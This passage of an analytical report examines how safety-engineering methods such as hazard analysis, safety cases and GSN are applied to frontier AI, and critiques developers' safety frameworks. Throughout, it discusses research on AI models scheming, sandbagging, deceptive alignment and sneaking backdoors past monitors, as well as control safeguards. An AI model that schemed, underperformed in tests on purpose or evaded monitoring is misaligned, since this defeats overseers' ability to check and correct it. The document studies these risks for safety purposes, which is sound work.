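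Software makes the problem worse because there may be no meaningful failure rate to put into the calculation. A metal part wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but a design error in a program causes the same failure every time the right conditions arise. STPA therefore leaves out likelihood and considers the worst case. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method for systems that learn by trial and error, does the same.

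Carlucci and colleagues apply similar reasoning to loss of control. A risk model needs a sequence of steps, a probability for each and past records to check them against. Analysts of cyberattacks have decades of records and a standard list of the steps attackers take. Catastrophic loss of control over AI has no agreed list of steps and no past cases, and tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave are still immature. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because numbers drawn from public documents would have seemed more reliable than they were.

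A company still has to decide whether to launch. If it launches, it has in effect judged the risk acceptable, whether or not anyone wrote down a figure. Employers in other industries have faced the same problem under British safety law. They must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it is hard to weigh the two without estimating how likely the accident is. Dung and Mai also want knowledge of shared failures to inform estimates of catastrophic risk, which would then inform decisions about which systems to build or release.

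Mylius suggests setting priorities without probabilities by starting with the hazards that lead to the worst losses. This works when hazards lead to different losses. But in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis, seven of the eight hazards could lead to the loss of human control over the company's systems, so severity alone would do little to rank them. A team with time to fix only two of them would have to judge which were more likely.

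Rough numbers can help with that judgement as long as nobody mistakes them for measurements. The one-in-five share in the example above is invented, but the arithmetic shows that the result depends far more on the common cause than on the number of safeguards. A safety team could use this arithmetic to decide what to investigate next, but not to certify that only 2% of dangerous cases will get through. Leveson's warning applies fully to a company that tries to certify this.

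## What did alignment researchers take from safety cases, and what did they leave behind?

Mylius started his hazard analysis from a sketch of a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Alignment researchers adopted safety cases in 2024, keeping the safety engineers' term, many of their references and often their diagrams. Safety engineers disagree about whether safety cases prevent accidents, and some who favour them think the alignment versions leave out the most useful parts.

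### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain formally introduced the safety case in 1965, for its nuclear industry (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Engineers in energy and transport had traditionally shown that something was safe by following detailed design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt this approach, because the rules did not push companies to examine the dangers of their own systems (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whose system is assumed unsafe until they give convincing reasons to think otherwise. British regulations of 1992 required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations, and *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes that railway and car standards require them too.

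In the earlier example of a company that uses a monitor to check its coding agent's work, the top claim of the safety case might be that the agent will not get a backdoor into the company's software over the next six months. That claim depends on several smaller ones: that the monitor notices backdoors, that no change goes live until the monitor has finished checking it, and that staff act on the monitor's alarms. The evidence that the monitor notices backdoors might be a test in which it found 98 of the 100 that engineers had planted.

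That result does not establish the claim by itself, because the agent might write backdoors unlike the planted ones. The safety case also needs an argument that explains why the test resembles the real danger. Writing the argument down lets sceptical readers see where to object. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, and the developer has to refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

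Engineers often draw the whole case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Claims go in rectangles, strategies for breaking them into smaller claims go in parallelograms, and references to data or test results serve as evidence at the bottom. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. Another common notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence, has much the same parts with plainer names.

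Engineers are supposed to start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. If the company learns during design that the monitor takes half an hour to finish, it can hold back every change until the monitor is done. A team that learns this in the week before launch has a strong incentive to argue that the delay doesn't matter.

A safety case also depends on the engineering that comes before it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, put the case last in a list of eight steps in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). Engineers first describe the environment, write requirements, analyse hazards, turn the hazards into safety requirements and check that these cover every hazard. They then specify, build and verify the system. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from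 poor verification. They attribute the accidents to safety requirements that failed to deal properly with a hazard, such as the failure of a single sensor in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### How doubt accumulates

When a top claim needs every one of its sub-claims to be true, small doubts add up. If a company is 95% confident in each of five sub-claims, and the doubts are independent, its confidence in the top claim is

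0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77%.

| Number of sub-claims | Top claim, if each sub-claim is held at 95% | What each sub-claim needs for 95% at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% |

Independence matters less for sub-claims that must all be true than it does for layered safeguards. If a safety case rests on five sub-claims, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true lies between 75%, if no two would ever be wrong together, and 95%, if they would all be wrong at the same time. A company can raise its confidence in a claim by giving two separate arguments for it, but only if no single mistake would defeat both.

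Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between how safe a system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. They gloss 95% confidence as an expectation of being wrong one time in twenty. For severe risks, the chance of being wrong can easily outweigh the risk that the case sets out to measure. Buhl and colleagues illustrate a safety case with a target of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its system meets this target, and that if the argument is wrong, the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about

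0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 per year,

which is 500 times the target. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken, so making the system look even safer on paper would accomplish nothing.

This is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby think that critical systems need different methods, not just more effort. They prefer arguments that rule out a hazard by design. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, and that argument is far more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Red teaming and random tests of an AI model give much weaker assurance, because nobody has a theory of how far the results extend beyond the cases tested.

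### The robber and the diamond

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, wrote the paper that shaped most of the alignment versions. One of them was David Krueger, who has called AI safety more than a technical problem. Governments and researchers were already asking developers for evidence that their systems were safe, but had said little about what would count. The paper divided the possible arguments into four types and compared them to reasons for believing that a robber won't steal a diamond:

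| Type of argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is a baby who cannot walk | The model cannot do the dangerous thing in any realistic setting |
| Control | The robber is in jail | The model and its users cannot get around restrictions such as monitoring |
| Trustworthiness | The robber could steal it but is committed to obeying the law | The model will go on behaving in use as it did in tests |
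| Deference | A reliable security manager says it is safe | An AI adviser judges safety at least as well as people do |

To make an inability argument, a red team first lists ways a model, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. It then devises harmless proxy tasks, such as answering basic questions about bioweapons, that a model would have to manage before it could carry out the plans on the list. Developers train the model further on human demonstrations of these tasks, in case it is hiding what it can do. If it still fails the tasks, they infer that it can't carry out the plans either.

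The list is the weak point, because no red team will think of everything. The inability argument also stops working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues think an AI able to do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. They expect developers to move from inability arguments to arguments based on control, then trustworthiness, and finally deference. They rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very capable AI, and none got full marks on all three.

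Some of this is close to what the system safety critics wanted. Clymer and colleagues analyzed an "AI macrosystem" rather than the model alone. It includes people, such as the contractors who review outputs flagged by GPT-4's safeguards. They cited Leveson's warning that safety arguments omit important dangers and that reviewers may not notice. To address this, they proposed that independent experts write a "risk case" against each safety case. They also wanted auditors to keep checking after release and to revoke approval if the safety argument stopped holding.

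However, they modelled their procedure on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, an older method that examines how each part of a system might fail and so can miss accidents in which no part fails. The procedure's final step does consider interactions between subsystems, but the subsystems are mostly AI models and their monitors. The procedure also lets developers give each claim a probability and combine these into an overall estimate, so the arithmetic in the table applies to the result.

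Buhl and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained how companies and regulators might use safety cases. Their version consists of objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They depart from established practice on scope. Britain's Ministry of Defence defines a safety case in terms of "a given application in a given operating environment". Buhl and colleagues wrote that a frontier AI safety case need not be restricted to a specific use, and that the setting would often involve many people using the system in open-ended ways. That describes the market accurately, but it removes the defined use and setting that Dobbe thinks a hazard analysis needs before it can begin. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through some representative applications in detail to find out whether the methods are good enough for any of them.

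### From sketches to a published case

AISI made safety cases a research programme in 2024. In *Safety cases at AISI*, it warned readers not to expect high confidence from the first sketches, which were meant to identify what was still unknown. It also asked for counter-cases and red teams that look for evidence against safety.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. In work led by the evaluation company Apollo Research, Mikita Balesni and colleagues considered how tests could support a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Other safety case sketches rely on monitoring and containment, or on training models by having them debate each other. Anthropic also published its own sketches. The Singapore Consensus and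 the International AI Safety Report took their definitions of a safety case from this literature.

By 2025, AISI was presenting safety cases as a way for developers to carry out their published safety policies. This was the theme of another paper called *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues. A companion article by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, gave practical examples. An engineering team deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about robbing banks could consult a safety case that developers update throughout the project. After a jailbreak appears on social media, responders could check whether the case had already accounted for it.

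Buhl, Hilton and colleagues also admitted that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI. They didn't know how to word the top claim, which notation to use, how to quantify confidence or how far test results generalise. They were also unsure whether future models might deliberately underperform in tests (sandbagging). These gaps affect the substance of a safety case, since a company that can't state its top claim precisely doesn't yet know what it is trying to show.

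### The York appraisal

The most thorough criticism comes from people who want safety cases to succeed. Feakins and colleagues work at the University of York, where Timothy Kelly set out GSN in his doctoral thesis. They coined the term "alignment safety cases" for the versions written by alignment researchers and frontier developers, and concluded that these differ sharply from the safety cases they are based on.

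Their main complaint is that alignment researchers test a finished model instead of showing that its developers designed it to be safe. They write that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the danger. Testing an engine by firing birds into it is only one step in that process. Clymer and colleagues wrote about deployment decisions, but said others could adapt their framework to training. A safety case covering a model's whole life would also explain what the developer removed from the training data, or why managers chose to build a model whose reasoning people can no longer read.

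This criticism is fair, although AI developers have less to work with than engine designers. An engineer can predict how a blade will behave from its shape and material. Nobody can predict how a model will behave from a list of training decisions, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby say that specifying and verifying a trained system is so hard. A record of careful decisions could therefore supplement the tests but not replace them. It could show, for example, whether the developer had trained the model on the same kind of test it later passed, which the tests cannot show.

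Feakins and colleagues found a more basic mistake in the cyberattack template, which attaches evidence directly to the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument connecting the two. To conclude "no risk" from a model's failure at a set of hacking tasks, the developer would have to argue that the tasks cover everything an attacker might want help with, and a reviewer would probably challenge that step first.

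Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the lifecycle into pieces, as Hilton and colleagues do when they propose, for example, a separate "pretraining safety case". Decisions made early in training affect what later safeguards have to deal with, so each case could be sound while the overall argument is not. This objection is weaker than the others, because Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that conventional safety cases analyse individual components as well as the whole system. Separate cases do no harm if somebody is responsible for the argument that joins them.

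The sharpest disagreement is about organisations. Feakins and colleagues read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about an organisation and its training culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the reverse may be true, since people understand the most capable systems least and therefore depend most on the organisation around them. Both views have some merit, because as models improve, arguments about the organisation become more necessary but less sufficient. Good management can't by itself show that a model will not outwit its overseers, but any safeguard that relies on people needs good management to work. In Mylius's scenario, for example, the team detects a leak but lacks the authority to stop the agent.

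Feakins and colleagues also question how the field decides what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, such as events that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. By that standard, giving a model the wrong goal might count as a hazard only if the expected damage were that large. A safety engineer would record the wrong goal either way and then ask what losses it could lead to.

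These points matter because alignment researchers recommend safety cases on the grounds that safety-critical industries use them. If researchers leave out the methods those industries use, the industries' experience no longer supports the recommendation. Buhl and colleagues had already acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in their original industries, though most practitioners believe they do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 survey, similarly warns that frontier AI safety practices in general are often misaligned with established risk management.

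The York researchers' argument is weaker where it assumes that the engineers' tradition suits AI. They complain that some alignment work mixes safety with security, which engineers have historically argued for in separate cases. One contributor to an alignment forum made the same observation but argued that the risks AI companies want to address with safety cases all involve an adversary, either a person or the AI itself. A reactor does not work against its inspectors, and methods for writing safety cases that account for an adversary are still experimental. If the contributor is right, alignment researchers departed from the tradition partly because AI poses a different problem.

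### What a York-style case looks like

Feakins and colleagues drew up an example of their own in GSN. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They chose two of the many events that could defeat it:

- The model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- The model is deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training while concealing other aims.

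For each event, the tree has separate branches for what the developer does during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence under the branches comes from published alignment research, so the example keeps that evidence but reorganizes it.

In their example about weapons, a model can provide information on the subject because its training data covers it and is too large to clean completely. Training on human feedback makes the model less likely to provide it, but people can still get around this. The developer therefore adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and training on human feedback may also have made the model more likely to flatter its users. A named risk owner then has to decide whether to accept these side effects or spend more on reducing them.

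Naming a person who accepts the remaining risk improves on most alignment sketches. Feakins and colleagues note that in a standard risk assessment, even a negligible chance of human extinction makes the severity seem infinite. They think the British test of gross disproportion eases this problem, because it lets the risk owner go ahead once further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. But if the possible loss is unlimited, hardly any cost of preventing it looks disproportionate, so the problem may recur.

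The example works less well for deceptive alignment. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But those percentages come from tests that a deceptively aligned model may have learned to pass, and a better diagram cannot show whether this has happened.

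### Outsiders review DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined it as they would a case for a safety-critical product in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The six reviewers, several of whom had worked on hazard analysis or safety cases before, each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified the case's top-level claim for them and had a chance to comment on their draft.

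DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. It concluded from its tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument and DeepMind's decision to release its tests, but found that the argument lacked much of what a safety engineer would look for first.

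DeepMind had not defined severe harm or specified whether its safety case covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards attached to it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with its about 185,000 employees and its responsibility for Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers had no hazard analysis to examine and could not tell whether anyone had used the case to decide about deployment or it was only research.

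They used two accidents to dispute the first part of the argument. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Nobody involved needed to be stealthy, because they had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed.

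CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, because a model that could slip one such change past review would not need to deceive anyone for long. Knight Capital is a poor one, because its loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the safety case's reviewers had set as their own threshold for severe harm, alongside at least 100 deaths as an alternative. DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as harm to humanity, a standard that CrowdStrike might not meet either. The safety case did not define severe harm, so whether these incidents count against it depends on which definition is used.

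The reviewers judged that DeepMind's results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The case holds if the model lacks either ability, but a sandbagging model could fail both sets of tests, so the two results can't be treated as independent evidence.

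Like the York researchers, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues objected to relying on tests of the product alone. Aviation, car-making and nuclear power also require evidence about how a company develops its products and manages safety. The reviewers said the gaps reflected the state of the field and were not specific to DeepMind. They also worried that criticism might discourage companies from publishing such cases, which is a reasonable fear, since a company can avoid that criticism by not publishing.

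### Would companies write honest ones?

Some of the strongest doubts about safety cases come from within alignment research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, has argued that AI companies probably won't produce high-assurance safety cases if AI develops quickly. By high assurance he means roughly that a company has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime. He put the chance that companies could make such a case at under 20% if they built AI that outperforms top human experts at practically all cognitive work within four years.

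One obstacle is security, since the company would have to protect the model from the best-resourced hackers of the most powerful states. Another is scheming. Greenblatt could imagine evidence good enough to reduce his estimated probability of scheming to 3%, but only in an optimistic scenario that he considered about 15% likely. The remaining safeguards would still have to cut the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. These numbers are his personal judgements, but the structure of the argument is sound, because being fairly sure that a model is harmless is much easier than being sure enough for a safety case.

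Greenblatt also doubted that a company would stop if it could not make a safety case, because a pause might last for years and its competitors would carry on. He thought a relatively responsible company might even be right to continue, since it could use its AI to reduce the danger from others. In the nuclear industry, safety cases were meant to stop work that could not be shown to be safe, and they would not serve that purpose if AI companies continued without them.

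In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt added that writing safety cases would harm researchers' judgement. They would have to argue that a model is safe, under pressure to make the company look good, while everyone knew that the launch would go ahead regardless. He would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence for and against a model's safety, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. Independent experts would check the contents and the redactions.

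Greenblatt considered the objection that this demands too little of companies. Developers control most of the evidence, so if nobody requires them to prove safety, people may mistake a lack of evidence for a sign of safety. Greenblatt agreed that the burden of proof should fall on developers. But he expected an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and he didn't think exposing a bad safety case would alarm enough people to stop a company. A reader replied that renaming the document would hardly affect what its writers were willing to admit.

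Clymer disagrees about the effect on researchers. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, he says that most of the value of safety cases will come from clearer thinking, and that writing about them improved his own. It made him consider failures too rare to appear in tests but likely to occur among millions of users. Clymer and Greenblatt may both be right, because Clymer was working out what a good case would require and had no product to defend. An experiment could help settle the matter by giving two groups the same evidence about a model with a known flaw, asking one to write a safety case and the other a risk report, and checking which group mentioned the flaw.

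Anthropic has since published risk reports on whether its models might sabotage its work, and the evaluator METR has reviewed them. So at least one developer has tried something close to what Greenblatt proposed.

### Choosing a side among safety engineers

Leveson had raised the problem of biased judgement years earlier. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, some Americans wanted the US to adopt British-style safety cases for offshore drilling, and she wrote a paper against the idea. In 2014 she summarised the paper for other safety engineers in a mailing-list discussion headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. She said that people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers who follow the argument are prone to the same confirmation bias. She also thought the approach demands impractical levels of expertise from regulators, and she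 preferred detailed rules based on past accidents.

The Nimrod inquiry supported her on the first point. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led it, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and "missed the key dangers". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that he called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He described a culture of paper safety. In such a culture, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Hobbs cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

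According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risks rather than assume safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the organisation itself. Clymer and colleagues took up the name, but their risk case would accompany the safety case, whereas Haddon-Cave's was meant to replace it. Feakins and colleagues add that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Its reasons are worth looking into, but a ministry's decision about its own paperwork does not show that an independent case against an AI model would be useless.

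Some of Leveson's objections have held up better than others. She wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson called this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Comparing industries proves little in any case, because governments tend to demand safety cases where the work is already dangerous.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, at York, replied to Leveson that confirmation bias was a credible worry, but that some criticisms rested on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Habli also co-wrote the 2026 appraisal, which found that alignment researchers do write theirs mostly at the end. The standard defence against Leveson therefore doesn't apply to alignment safety cases.

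By adopting safety cases, alignment researchers sided with a largely British school of safety engineering against Leveson's. Buhl and colleagues recommended safety cases while acknowledging, citing Leveson among others, that they can give a false sense of assurance. They valued the flexibility of letting a developer choose whatever methods suit a new system. Leveson prefers rules based on past accidents, an approach that would be hard to follow for catastrophes that have never happened. But flexibility also benefits companies, because it lets them choose the claims, the evidence and the tests.

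Some alignment researchers are closer to Leveson than to the York researchers on fixed standards. Clymer and colleagues wanted regulators to turn safety arguments into fixed standards wherever possible, because these are more objective. Feakins and colleagues criticised this as a misunderstanding, since safety cases exist to avoid rigid rules. Clymer and colleagues may have misunderstood safety cases, but their proposal is sensible when a regulator lacks the expertise to judge each argument afresh.

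The two schools agree on more than their dispute suggests. One participant in the *NYTimes* discussion found that the main scientific disagreement was about whether an explicit argument makes confirmation bias worse. The participant thought all safety work needs strong review, while Leveson held that detailed rules make review easier. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades on safety cases, name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of the method. They recommend recording every doubt and writing counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. When Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's case, they followed Leveson's advice by setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They also recommended that developers give reviewers the kind of control diagram used in STPA.

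## Do safety cases and safety frameworks constrain what AI developers do?

A safety case restrains a company only if someone with the power to stop the work has to find it convincing. AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. The frameworks also cover when developers will make safety cases and who will judge them. Those in force in 2026 leave companies a lot of room to proceed. OpenAI still halted important work twice that year and shelved a finished model, but it was responding more to its models' behavior, in and outside tests, than to any safety case.

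### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, originally defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July.

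Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding standards are recommendations for the industry. For example, if an AI system has extensive access to sensitive assets and can act independently and deceive people well enough to make sabotage plausible, its developer should make "a strong argument" that the system will not carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The argument might draw on code review, limits on what each system can access, monitoring, tests of the model's abilities, and evidence about its inclinations.

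This is a safety case under another name. But Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It promises to publish Risk Reports that describe its models, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It says it also expects to meet the industry standard, but does not guarantee it.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Greenblatt had predicted that competition would lead companies to continue developing AI even if they could not make a safety case, and Anthropic's policy now gives much the same reason. Saying so is more honest than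 leaving in place a promise it expected to break. The policy's strictest standard therefore binds Anthropic only when it is confident that its competitors are following the same standard.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He described flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle.

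The firmest remaining commitments are about publishing. Anthropic has to publish Risk Reports, with some redactions, and aims to have credible outsiders review them. Anthropic says that since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, can ask for an external review and has to approve the reviewers. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will grade itself on them in public. One goal is to keep complete logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals by early April. One of these was to launch several ambitious security projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. So non-binding goals can lead to real work,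 although the company chooses the goals.

The Risk Reports resemble what Greenblatt asked for in place of safety cases. In a traditional safety case, an engineer tries to show that the risk is below a limit set beforehand, whereas Anthropic's reports explain whether the company believes that a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. It is reasonable for a society to ask whether they do, but a company that earns money from the model is badly placed to answer, so it matters who reviews the reports.

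### Google's safety case comes late

Google uses the engineers' term "safety case" in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). The framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some path that Google has foreseen, such as helping with a cyberattack. The April version added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels. If a model has reached neither tier, Google deems its risk acceptable. If it has reached a critical level, Google applies mitigations and writes a safety case to inform its judgement of the remaining risk. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

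The requirement starts late and has large exceptions. For misuse risks, the assessment of remaining risk applies only to external releases, so Google can keep developing the model and using it internally without one. For risks from models that can do AI research, the assessment also covers high-risk internal uses, but not further development. Google DeepMind based its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the model's lack of stealth and situational awareness. Version 3.1 of its framework places those abilities in the tracked tier, but generally requires a safety case only for those in the critical tier.

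Google's rules fit the York researchers' complaint that alignment safety cases come too late to influence a model's design. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to an earlier step, because a model that stays below every threshold passes regardless of how people plan to use it. Google considers the scope of a deployment only for models that have crossed a threshold.

The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but its new governance section thin. It also points out that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

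### When competitors set the standard

When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may also consider the capabilities and safeguards of competitors' public models. It reasons that releasing another model adds little risk if those models are just as capable and poorly protected.

A refinery could not excuse a leak because a neighboring refinery was also leaking. The argument is somewhat stronger for misuse of AI, because a criminal who can't get help from one chatbot can try another. But every company can make this argument. If five companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own release will change little as long as the other four go ahead. All five then pass the test and release their models.

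The reasoning fails completely for a model that causes harm on its own, since one company's runaway agent does not make another's less harmful. Google's rules seem to reflect this. Their considerations for deploying models with dangerous research abilities include the models' tendencies and past incidents, but not rival products. However, Google may compare itself with other companies for both kinds of risk when it judges whether a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are protected well enough against theft.

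### OpenAI's two rulebooks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and revised in 2025, has two thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical capability, it also requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, the company's top leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

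Sam Coggins and colleagues argued in a 2025 academic analysis that this framework does not guarantee any mitigation of risk. OpenAI states the rule about High capability without exceptions, but the people who decide which safeguards are sufficient can overrule the safety group. The framework makes it embarrassing for OpenAI's leaders to release a dangerous model without safeguards, but it does not give anyone below the board the power to stop them.

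In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it meets new legal requirements. The framework defines a severe harm as one that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also promises to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Recording those conditions is good safety engineering because staff then know in advance what news should make them reopen a decision.

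The framework sorts models into tiers for each kind of risk. The tiers for loss of control range from models that deceive only when heavily prompted to models that monitoring cannot reliably catch. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except in the area of AI self-improvement.

### A legal duty as a rival explanation

Companies may write frameworks because the law requires them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the two main sets of rules. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by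 signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind's version history begins in May 2024. Both dates are before either set of rules applied, so the law cannot explain these first frameworks. According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But the law does explain much of what companies have written since. OpenAI says it designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of these laws, so its promise to record why a risk is acceptable may owe more to regulators than to safety engineers.

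A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise little. Anthropic and OpenAI both address legal requirements in documents separate from their main policies. This may keep lawyers from watering down the main policies, which are more ambitious, but it may also prevent regulators from enforcing them. For example, OpenAI's commitment to have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model is in its main policy, the Preparedness Framework.

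The companies themselves are now asking for more regulation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026) that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements in the United States and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He said that the recent jump in capabilities had led the company to endorse some bills it had not supported before. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. It is consistent for a company to say it cannot stop alone and to ask for rules that would make everyone stop.

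### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI studied what the frameworks commit companies to do. They scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published all 780 scores, each with quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The study also worked out the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion:

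| Area | Median developer | Best existing commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: reducing the risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: judging how large they are and how much is acceptable | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The first and fourth rows are the most revealing. Even the best commitments on analysis score only 28%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure many of these risks. Governance should be easier, because other industries worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer or carry out an internal audit. Between them, the twelve developers have already promised most of what the governance criteria require, but no single developer has promised all of it, and the typical one scores 20%. The system safety critics have said all along that their lessons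 about management need no breakthrough in AI research, and this gap suggests that developers have not applied the easiest lessons.

Nearly all the developers shared three weaknesses. Most scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already listed, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had.

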